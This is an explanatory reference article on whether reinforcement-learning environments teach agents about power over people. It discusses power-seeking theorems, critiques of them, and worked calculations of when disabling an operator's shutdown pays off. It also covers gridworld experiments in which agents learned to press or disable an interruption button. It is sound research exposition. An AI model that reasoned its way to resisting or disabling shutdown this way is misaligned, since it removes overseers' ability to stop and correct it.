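# What a training environment must contain for an agent to learn about power over humans

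## What it means for a trained agent to understand power over people

In reinforcement learning, a program gets better at a task by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. This method produced systems that play Go and StarCraft at a professional level, and AI companies now use it to train language models to write code and operate software. The program learns whatever helps its score during training. Whether it learns anything about power over people, such as who can switch it off or who controls the things it needs, depends on what the training contained.

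### How reinforcement learning works

Suppose engineers build a simulated warehouse with a robot that carries crates to a loading bay. The program controlling the robot is the learner. The state of the warehouse at any moment includes where the crates are, how full the battery is, and whether the supervisor is standing by the door. The learner observes some or all of the state and picks an action, such as moving or lifting. The simulation then computes the next state and returns a reward, say one point for every crate that reaches the bay. An episode is one shift of 500 steps, after which the warehouse resets. Training adds up only the reward within the episode, so whatever would have happened afterward has no direct effect on how training changes the learner.

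The learner's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In modern systems a neural network computes it. Algorithms differ a good deal in the details, but roughly, training makes actions likelier when more reward than usual follows them, and rarer when less does. Engineers often also set a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are, so that training pushes up the total

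$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. With γ at 0.9 it counts for about 0.00003, and the learner gets practically no push towards anything that slow to pay off.

The agent learns all of this from differences in reward. Barber and Denain interviewed people in the business of building training environments for a newsletter published by the research institute Epoch AI. They explain the point with GRPO, an algorithm for training language models that compares several attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards the ones that scored better. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. Several of their interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Likewise, if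 nothing the supervisor in the warehouse does ever changes how many crates arrive, the agent has no reason to treat her as anything but a moving obstacle.

The word "environment" causes some confusion here because it has two uses. Barber and Denain use it for the actions open to a model and the surroundings that determine their effects, and they treat the task and its grader as separate. In the older usage, which they also describe, the environment includes the reward function and the distribution of starting states. The older usage is better for asking what a learner could pick up, because training gives a learner no reason to treat a supervisor who doesn't affect reward differently from any background object.

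The warehouse learner's network begins as random numbers, so everything it learns about the supervisor has to come from the simulation. Developers of language models, by contrast, first train a network to predict huge amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. They apply reinforcement learning afterwards, with tasks like repairing a bug in a code repository or finding the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website. By then, the model has already been trained on text about supervisors, off switches and palace coups.

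### Power and strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines power as roughly anything that would help many different agents pursue many different goals in the environment they are in. What counts as power therefore depends on the environment. Money, for example, is power in most human societies but is useless in a game of Go. Carlsmith adds that one can think of this kind of power as having options, and refers readers to Alexander Turner and colleagues for a formal version.

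A toy case gives the intuition. An agent will end up in one of several rooms, and its goal gives each room a value drawn at random between 0 and 1. If it can reach only one room, it expects to get 1/2. If it can choose among $n$ rooms, it expects the best of them to be worth $n/(n+1)$, which is 3/4 for three rooms and 9/10 for nine. The calculation never asks what the agent's particular goal is. Switching the agent off is like locking it in one room, so on average over such goals it does better by staying on. (Whether the goals that training really produces look anything like random draws is another matter.)

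Some people use "power" to mean something larger in scale. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan), Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said he meant being able to decide how the world goes, without handing that power back to humans. A learner in a small simulation can only encounter the everyday kind of power.

Carlsmith calls an understanding of power "strategic awareness." An agent has it if it plans using a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping various forms of power over humans and the real world. He offers two test questions, which ask the agent what extra computing power would do for it and how things would go if it resisted being switched off. A strategically aware agent's models would let it answer these about as well as a human can, and it would plan with those same models. He allows that strategic awareness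 comes in degrees.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, fails the test. Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, but its models represent only the game. It has no way to represent a data centre or a person who could unplug it, and more games of Go would not have changed that. He thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they combine a fairly simple map-based model for the route with short-range predictions about traffic. Even if a language model like GPT-3 represented the world in enough detail, it would have to use that representation to make plans, not just to give good answers about off switches.

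Two questions make a coarse test, and a given training environment may contain some of the relevant material and none of the rest. Carlsmith's examples of seeking power include getting hold of money or computing resources, misleading people, manipulating attempts to monitor the system, and resisting shutdown. Acts like these draw on five lessons that a learner could acquire separately. A learner that had mastered each would be able to predict the following:

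- operators: which people or agents can direct, correct or stop it, and when they are likely to;
- oversight: what someone watching will notice, how she will judge it, and what she will do as a result;
- shutdown: what happens to its task after someone stops it, and what leads people to do so;
- persuasion: how telling a person something will change what that person believes and then does;
- resource control: what holding a thing now would let it do later, and what others could no longer do without it.

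In the warehouse, competing for a charging point would be enough to teach robots something about controlling resources, even without any humans present. A robot might also learn to predict perfectly when the supervisor will stop it without learning that she has beliefs. For each lesson, the environment must contain control that varies, that the learner can influence and discover, and that lasts long enough to affect reward.

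### Knowing, being able and being inclined

Learning all five lessons would not by itself make an agent want power or enable it to get any. Discussions of AI risk often conflate understanding power, wanting it, and being able to get it.

Knowing how power works means being able to predict how people gain and lose it. A political scientist can know in detail how governments fall without being able to remove anyone from office. The ability to gain power depends on skill and circumstances, and an agent can have it with little understanding. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games, yet Carlsmith calls it an open question whether it does anything close to representing their long-term consequences. It may instead rely on a very large number of good habits. A disposition to seek power is separate from both knowledge and ability, and concerns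 what the agent pursues when it has the chance.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be able to model power accurately. This seems hard to deny for a system that good at all three in the real world. But we can't infer from it that narrower systems can model power, and Carlsmith warns that arguments from "humans do this task using that capability" to "so machines will need it too" have quite a poor track record.

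Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* sorts the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. Agency includes a world model good enough to recognise routes to power and enough coherence to carry out a plan. Humans often lack that coherence. The earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. Motivation requires the agent to care about outcomes at least a little, and over a long enough period. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Incentives depend on whether seeking power beats the best alternative, given the chance of failure, how bad failure would be and what the agent would have to do along the way.

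The usual reason to expect an agent that understands power to pursue it is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly any goal, so an agent that plans and understands this will by default seek some. Carlsmith accepts a version of this for systems with problematic goals, but he treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. It plans cleverly to keep doing so but never considers gaining power for itself. Training might instil such a habit of thought, although he calls it "a delicate dance" to get a capable planner to keep overlooking something so useful.

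He makes a related point about people, whose disposition to seek power may show only when getting it takes little effort or sacrifice. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but most will never devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the mathematical results that others cite in support of convergence, including one by Turner and colleagues. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that his own earlier work left the idea too vague. This dispute doesn't bear on whether a learner could come to know how power works, which is a good reason to keep the questions separate.

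### How much does the environment matter?

Not everyone agrees that the difficulty lies in the environment. The best-known argument for the importance of environments is Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Ngo asks how much better a generally intelligent system would do in a given training environment than one with a collection of narrow tricks, and how easily training would produce the general system. Training makes small adjustments, each in whatever direction improves the score at that point, so it can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist.

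The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments greatly reward general intelligence and let training reach it without getting stuck. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and that even large collections of separate tasks will mostly produce narrow skills unless they have some special features. Even if general intelligence is the best possible policy in an environment, training might never reach it. On a smaller scale, training can fail to teach an agent about power for the same reason. The agent might gain many crates from fully understanding its supervisor, but none from its first clumsy steps towards that understanding.

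Ngo was very uncertain but thought the hard paths hypothesis plausible, mainly because of the field's history. Researchers had kept choosing tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, first chess and later Go and StarCraft, and kept getting systems that were good at the game and little else. Humans did evolve in an environment nobody designed, but Ngo argued that this doesn't show such environments are common, because only creatures that had become intelligent could consider the question, and they would find such an environment in their past however rare it was. He proposed imagining that other animals had as many neurons as humans, without the extra weight or energy use, and a hundred million years in which only their brains could evolve. He expected most would never reach advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws.

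One of the readers who objected in the comments under Ngo's post thought environments were clearly not what held the field back. The reader argued that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a decent simulator, that researchers had more Atari games than any single system could master, and that in reinforcement learning, computing power amounts to data. Ngo replied that progress on existing environments is weak evidence about what better ones would do, but conceded that his claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. He also asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on.

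Another commenter thought the environment was already good enough and the obstacle was the network's architecture, because GPT-3, then a new language model from OpenAI, had acquired many human-like concepts from text. Ngo argued instead that if GPT-3 predicted text so well without (arguably) being able to reason, then predicting text must not require much reasoning, just as chess had turned out not to. He relied on the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises Sutton's 2019 argument as the claim that the biggest leaps come from massive computation and learning with little built-in human knowledge. If that is right, what a system knows has to come mostly from its environment.

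The compute reply and the environment reply now look more compatible. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit major recent gains to AI companies spending more computing power on reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain report the same growth but call creating tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", because much of that computing is wasted without good ones. Spending still favors computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

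Language models changed the argument more than any of the replies did. Rohin Shah, summarising Ngo's post for his Alignment Newsletter, said GPT-3 had already moved him towards thinking that the environment wouldn't be too hard to design. Ngo thought it plausible that training on text alone would level off before it produced reasoning. Starting with OpenAI's o1, companies then took models pretrained on text and trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and the models began to work through problems in ways that look like reasoning. *The Second Half*, a 2025 post by Shunyu Yao, divides reinforcement learning into algorithm, environment and priors (what a system brings before training starts), and lists massive language pretraining as one ingredient of the recipe that finally worked.

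In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's fixed prior knowledge cannot by itself adapt to how a particular environment responds over a long task. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next generation of agents to learn mostly from their own experience, in which case what they learn would again depend heavily on their environments.

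Pretraining greatly changes what an agent knows about power. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that training on internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation, and by 2025 he thought that existing AI agents met many of his conditions for agency and motivation. A pretrained model controlling the warehouse robot would know from the start what a supervisor is, but it would still have to learn whether this supervisor ever affects the crates.

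## When reward makes control worth learning about

Suppose the warehouse supervisor occasionally switches the robot off mid-shift. If the robot moves fewer crates and gets less reward as a result, it has a reason to learn to predict her. It can learn about controlling the situation only if its own behaviour also affects what she does. If she stops every robot at noon regardless of what it is doing, the robot can predict the stops from the time of day without learning anything about her.

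Going through the ways in which the lesson can fail gives five conditions:

1. Control is present and varies. Someone can stop, redirect or restrict the learner, and does so in some situations but not in others.
2. The learner can influence it. At least one available action changes whether, when or how the control falls on the learner.
3. The effects last. The change outlives the action that caused it, within the stretch of experience over which training adds up reward.
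4. Reward depends on it. The learner's total comes out higher or lower according to who controls what.
5. The learner can discover this. Its attempts during training sometimes include the action that matters, and the results let training tell that action from the rest.

This checklist is original to this reference and is not an established test. It covers what a learner can pick up from reward, and a language model that has read about off switches may need much less trial and error. A learner with no influence over the supervisor can still benefit from predicting her. For example, the robot might drop off the crate it is holding before she reaches the switch. It would then know her habits but nothing about gaining or losing control.

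### A run that an operator may end

A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. A learner earns 1 point per step. After each step, an operator ends the run with probability $p = 0.05$, so runs last 20 steps on average. The learner's only other option is to spend $k = 3$ steps earning nothing, after which the operator can no longer stop it. During those steps, the operator is just as likely to end the run as before. What the three steps involve doesn't affect the arithmetic.

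Let $V$ be the discounted total that the learner expects if it simply carries on. It gets 1 point now, and with probability $1-p$ it is in the same position one step later, so $V = 1 + \gamma(1-p)V$, which gives

$$V_{\text{carry on}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The alternative pays only if the learner gets past three chances of a stop, and the pay starts three steps late. After that it earns 1 point per step indefinitely, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. So

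$$V_{\text{protect}} = \frac{(\gamma(1-p))^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor γ | Carry on | Spend three steps on protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.90 | 6.25 |
| 0.91 | 7.38 | 7.18 |
| 0.92 | 7.94 | 8.35 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 83.2 |

Protection becomes worth more than carrying on between 0.91 and 0.92. At 0.99 it is worth almost five times as much, although the operator, the task and the available actions are the same as at 0.90.

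Removing any one of the conditions removes the incentive. With $p = 0$ and γ at 0.99, carrying on is worth 100, and the three unrewarded steps reduce that to 97. Carrying on is better at every discount factor below 1. If the operator still stops runs but no action affects her, the unrewarded steps reduce the value from 16.8 to 14.0. If protection wears off, it has to last at least five steps at this discount factor to make up for the three unrewarded steps. And if the learner lost nothing when the run was stopped, for example because points kept arriving at the same rate whether it was running or not, it would gain nothing from protection.

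The sign of the reward also matters. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) notes that an agent in an open-ended game will probably avoid ending it, because it can't affect its reward afterwards. The paper also cites an earlier model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, so the best policy is to shut down immediately. If each step in the example lost the learner a point instead of earning one, the learner would still have good reason to learn what makes the operator stop a run, but it would use that knowledge to make the run stop sooner.

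### How far ahead training looks

Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.99 matters so much because the benefit of protection comes from steps that would otherwise never have happened, and most of those are far in the future. An unprotected learner faces something like extra discounting, because it receives each future point only if the operator hasn't stopped the run. At γ = 0.99, the two effects multiply to 0.94, and protection raises this to 0.99 by removing the operator's part. At γ = 0.90, the designers' own discounting has already reduced the value of distant points to almost nothing, so protection adds little.

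A fixed episode length has a similar effect even without discounting. Over $T$ steps, carrying on earns $(1-0.95^T)/0.05$ points on average, and protection earns $0.95^3 \times (T-3)$. At 16 steps carrying on is slightly ahead, 11.20 to 11.15. At 17 steps protection leads by 12.00 to 11.64, and at 100 steps it leads by 83.2 to 19.9. The 500-step warehouse shift is therefore easily long enough to make protection the better choice, unless the engineers also set γ at 0.90, in which case its length hardly matters.

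The same point holds for goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and adds that, for that goal, survival is useful only until the coffee is fetched. Goals of broader scope make survival and resources useful for much longer, and the paper's concern is with these goals.

Training can credit an action for a distant reward within the same episode, but not for a reward in a later episode. Suppose episodes last 10 steps, and the three unrewarded steps protect the learner in all later episodes but not in the current one. They lower the current episode's expected score from 8.0 to 5.2 and raise each later episode's from 8.0 to 10, so they increase the expected total over three or more episodes. But the training algorithm scores each episode separately. It makes the actions in the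 low-scoring episode less likely, including the three protective steps, and credits the higher scores later on to whatever the learner does in those later episodes.

Designers can change this by summing reward across runs, which in effect joins them into one long episode. The boundary limits only what an agent learns directly from reward. The agent might still come to care about what happens after an episode because of how it generalises or what it learned before, but no reward would have corrected its beliefs about those later effects.

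### Finding out by chance

An action can be well worth taking and still never occur in training. If a new learner chooses at random among four actions at each step, it produces a particular 3-step sequence once in 64 tries on average, and a particular 10-step sequence once in $4^{10}$, or about a million. To have a 95 per cent chance of producing the sequence at least once, the learner needs about 190 tries for the short one and over 3 million for the long one. The operator increases these numbers somewhat, since only 86 per cent of 3-step attempts finish without being stopped.

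These odds apply at the beginning, when the learner chooses evenly among its actions, and they get worse as it improves at the rewarded task. Once it picks the rewarded action 85 per cent of the time and each of the other three 5 per cent, a sequence that needs three of those other actions comes up once in 8,000 tries. So a learner that becomes competent early can nearly stop gathering evidence that something else would earn more reward. Engineers often slow this decline by adding random exploration or small bonuses for novelty.

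Even when the sequence does occur, its value may not be obvious from the score. In a 20-step episode without discounting, protection is the better policy on average, scoring 14.6 points to 12.8. But a protected run can never score more than 17, because three steps earn no reward, whereas about 42 per cent of unprotected runs score 18 or more by luck. An algorithm like GRPO, which compares a handful of attempts, will often rank an unprotected run highest and reinforce the worse policy. The difference in averages becomes clear only over many runs. In a 100-step episode, the gap is so wide that luck rarely hides it.

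Full protection is easier to learn when steps along the way bring partial benefits. If a single unrewarded step cut the risk of a stop from 5 to 3 per cent, that step alone would raise the value of the run from 16.8 to 23.7 at γ = 0.99, and a random learner would try it one time in four. Training could then build up to full protection in stages, each of which raises the value of the run. This is a small-scale example of Ngo's contrast between easy and hard paths.

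### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculation so far takes a single reward and asks what it makes worthwhile. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what happens across all the rewards that a designer might have chosen. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a finite set of states and actions in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. They measure an agent's power in a state $s$ by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

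$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get from $s$ under $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the credit for already being in $s$, and the factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. When each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, matching the one-room and two-room cases in the earlier toy example.

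Their main argument works by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose an agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward and can stay permanently in one of three states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being off gets the 3 in only two of them. With 999 other states to stay in, being off is best in one case out of a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version that also covers environments with chance in them. It shows that for most ways of shuffling any given set of rewards, the best policy avoids ending up in the shutdown state. They apply this result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the movement rules but discarding the score. Most rewards that could replace the score still make it better not to die immediately.

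The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the agent follows an optimal policy;
- "most" gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight;
- the shutdown result is for average reward, with no discounting. Other results in the paper hold at any discount factor but need symmetries that few environments have.

The model treats shutdown as a state the agent can enter or avoid. It has no operator who watches the agent, forms a view and can change her mind about switching it off. In terms of the five conditions, the theorem takes an environment in which shutdown is possible, avoidable and permanent, and shows that reward will usually depend on avoiding it. It doesn't show whether a learner would discover this, because it is about optimal policies, which by definition have nothing left to discover.

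Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that this goal need not be the one the designers used. Many goals fit the same training behaviour. In CoinRun, a platform game that other researchers used as a test, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

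In the proof, the agent faces a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further states, none of which occurred in training. Suppose it has learned a goal under which shutdown is best. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it may be able to return to some other states repeatedly, so shutdown can be best only if its reward is larger than theirs. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these repeatable states makes the larger reward available many times, so staying on becomes best. The swapped goal fits the training data equally well, because training never visited either state. If there are $n$ suitable repeatable states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown under $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, or 90 per cent when $n = 9$.

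Discounting also matters here, because a repeatable state counts only if the agent can reach it soon enough for the repeated visits to be worth more than one immediate reward. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, the state counts when it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.90, or at most 459 steps away at γ = 0.99.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume a finite environment, a high discount factor, and rewards that are never negative. They also assume that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that the new situation leads nowhere the agent has been before. A less obvious assumption is that the agent already knows what the shutdown action does in the new situation, since it acts optimally there without having seen it in training. The theorem therefore describes what an agent would do with knowledge of shutdown, but doesn't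 explain how it would get that knowledge. A randomly initialized learner would have to get it from training, and here training contained no shutdown.

Gunter and colleagues study new situations that closely resemble the old one. Suppose that in some environment every policy within a certain distance of optimal shuts down within $N$ steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that distance of optimal will shut down within $N + 1$ steps on average. The exception is when the change adds a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave again, which they call playing dead. Even a tiny change of this kind can produce policies that never shut down. The result therefore depends on whether shutdown is permanent, a detail that someone building a simulation could easily get wrong.

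### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in several papers that little follows from these results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he would find money useful for many of his aims but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent may likewise have several goals, some of which count against taking power from anyone.

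On his reading, the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and neither requires harm to people. He cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, by leaving the agent fewer others to deal with. Turner and colleagues don't really dispute this. They offer only a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. The disagreement is about how far to rely on that conjecture, which has very little support in a model where no other agent makes decisions.

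Thorstad also gives an example against counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. A defender might accept this, but then building a Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or the defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. But then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do, and the argument that shutdown is only one state among many fails too. The second reply seems right to me for trained agents, because a real training reward rarely gives each state an independently drawn value.

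The objection most relevant to training concerns how an agent acquires its goals. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, most ways of reshuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but we can't infer from this how likely training was to produce the reshuffled values. Thorstad points out that the model of Turner and colleagues includes neither value learning nor a training environment.

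Krakovna and Kramar do include training, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes their assumption that it picks at random among the goals compatible with it. He writes that someone who comes across an unattended albino snake doesn't become likely to steal it just because no earlier experience involved an albino snake. What they learned about theft carries over. He thinks current AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them in new ones. CoinRun supports him only in part, because the agent did carry something over in an orderly way, but it was the wrong thing. Training narrows down the goals much more than a random draw would, but it can still produce one that nobody intended.

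Results about optimal policies also don't show what a system will learn in training. In his earlier paper on the theorems, Thorstad warns against confusing what training rewards with what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had partly addressed the worry about optimality by extending the results to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. But Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites that argument as a caution against reasoning from optimal policies to trained ones, and treats it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

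The worked example has the same limitation. Protection is the better policy, worth 83.2 against 16.8 for carrying on, but training may not reach it. Sometimes it does. In a small gridworld that Thorstad describes, ordinary reinforcement learners often lengthen the game to collect more coins. The designers of a particular training environment, though, don't need to count reward functions, because they know which one they chose. They can work out directly whether control affects the reward, over what period, and how many lucky steps the learner would need to discover that effect.

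The amount of power an agent can gain matters too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces the endless stream of rewards with finite decision trees and values only the final outcome. It concludes that convergence results are more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A simulated robot competing for a charging point has no such chance, so the results are less likely to predict what it does.

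Turner also describes how training might teach such things unintentionally. In his scenario, agents learn in groups on a broad range of tasks. Staying alive, gathering resources and forming coalitions all raise their scores, so they end up with goals that give weight to all three. He calls the scenario implausibly specific, but it would meet all five conditions. Thorstad allows that current training may give agents too little experience with shutdown requests and that more might make them safer; he denies only that the theorems show this.

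## Shutdown: learning from being interrupted

The theorems barely cover learners that encounter an off switch in training and adjust to it. A few experiments from 2017 to 2021 tested such learners on very small grids. These are old toy results, but they show that two learners can experience the same interruptions and develop different habits because their algorithms learn from that experience differently. The value calculation left this out.

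### An off switch on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced the best-known of these environments. An agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and the episode ends there or after 100 steps. The short route runs down a corridor with an interruption tile. An agent that enters the tile has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck there until the episode ends, still losing a point per step. A button elsewhere turns the tile off, but reaching the button takes extra steps.

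This tiny world meets all five conditions. The tile stops the agent on only some runs, the button prevents this for the rest of the episode, and random moves will eventually find the button. The reward at stake is also large. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away and the detour to the button adds 4 more. Ignoring discounting, the direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. The route past the button earns 36 every time. With these rewards, any detour shorter than 70 steps is worth making.

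Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to leave the button alone and neither seek nor avoid interruption, so they also scored its behaviour with a second function, hidden from the agent, which counts only the runs that the tile didn't interrupt. In the example, the direct route scores 40 on this function and the route via the button scores 36.

Two algorithms trained on the grid for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which extends DeepMind's earlier DQN algorithm, went straight to the goal and risked being interrupted on the tile. Their scores differed by only 4 points in the published graphs, so someone who looked at scores alone could easily have missed the difference in behavior.

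Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on a small change to its code. When the tile held the agent in place, the environment carried out "up" even though the agent had chosen "left". The researchers changed Rainbow to learn from "up", the action that was carried out, so it never attributed getting stuck to "left".

### Whether anyone presses the button in training

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) varied when the interruptions happened. The agent earns 10 points for each step on a blue cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walks a fixed route and occasionally presses a red button, which moves the agent away from the blue cell by remote control. The agent regains control some time later. It can also go to the red cell and disable the button. Training lasts 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

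The agent earns 11 fewer points for a step off the blue cell than for a step on it, so we can use the reward totals to calculate how long it spent off the cell.

| When the human uses the button | Reward per trial | Steps off the blue cell |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | 3 |
| Only after training | 5,655 | 395 |
| During training | 9,945 | 5 |
| During training, with a modified button | 9,967 | 3, as the agent experiences it |

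The agent that first met interruptions after training never disabled the button. The human pressed it 50 times, and each time the agent walked back to the blue cell. Training was over, so it couldn't learn from the presses. Training without interruptions had also taught it nothing about the button in advance, because going to the red cell had only ever wasted steps. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally around a kind of shutdown it has never met, which this agent had not learned to do.

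The agent that was interrupted during training took two extra steps to disable the button and saved about 390. Riedl and Harrison add that if the button were further from the blue cell, the agent would take much longer to discover this through random exploration.

Their modified button lets the human take control without affecting the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to learn from the interruption. When the human presses it, software connects the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation in which it is still on the blue cell earning points, while the human steers the physical machine. After the human lets go, a frozen copy of the policy returns the machine to the blue cell before the learner takes over again. The machine spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, but the agent's reward never dropped.

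Without the staged return, the agent's total fell to 9,758. The agent still never disabled the button in the original layout, but it disabled it every time after the researchers moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being off the blue cell. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their full method always works, and they assume that the agent can't inspect or change the software that does the switching.

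They also considered hiding the button from the agent's sensors and concluded that this wouldn't be enough. An agent that never detects the button can still learn that some action leads to longer trials and more reward.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

The results for A2C and Rainbow differed, as theory had predicted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had already proved that only some learning algorithms adapt to interruptions.

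The paper's opening example is another warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it in. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 points on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The human only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions have in effect changed its task.

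Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They treat an interruption as overriding the agent's action rather than as an event in its environment, and this choice is very important to the proofs.

Both of the main algorithms they study keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning moves it towards

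$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the maximum picks out the best action there, whatever the agent actually does. Sarsa moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the agent really takes next. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour that produces its data. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. The difference shows up even without an operator. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes Q-learning settling on a risky path because its updates leave out the random exploratory moves that may make the agent fall.

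An interruption enters Sarsa's updates in the same way as those random moves, through $a_{\text{next}}$. In the example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, a learner can stay in one place for 0.9 points per step or travel back and forth between two places for 1 point per step. With γ at 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and travelling is worth 2. If interruptions at the far end force the learner, at least half the time, to take an action that earns nothing, travelling is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay put, where nothing interrupts it. Q-learning still estimates the value of travelling as 2 and keeps setting out, so it earns less than Sarsa.

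Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update after an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, though their probability may slowly approach 1. The paper leaves open whether there is an easy fix for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient methods, a large family of policy-search methods, as not safely interruptible without modification.

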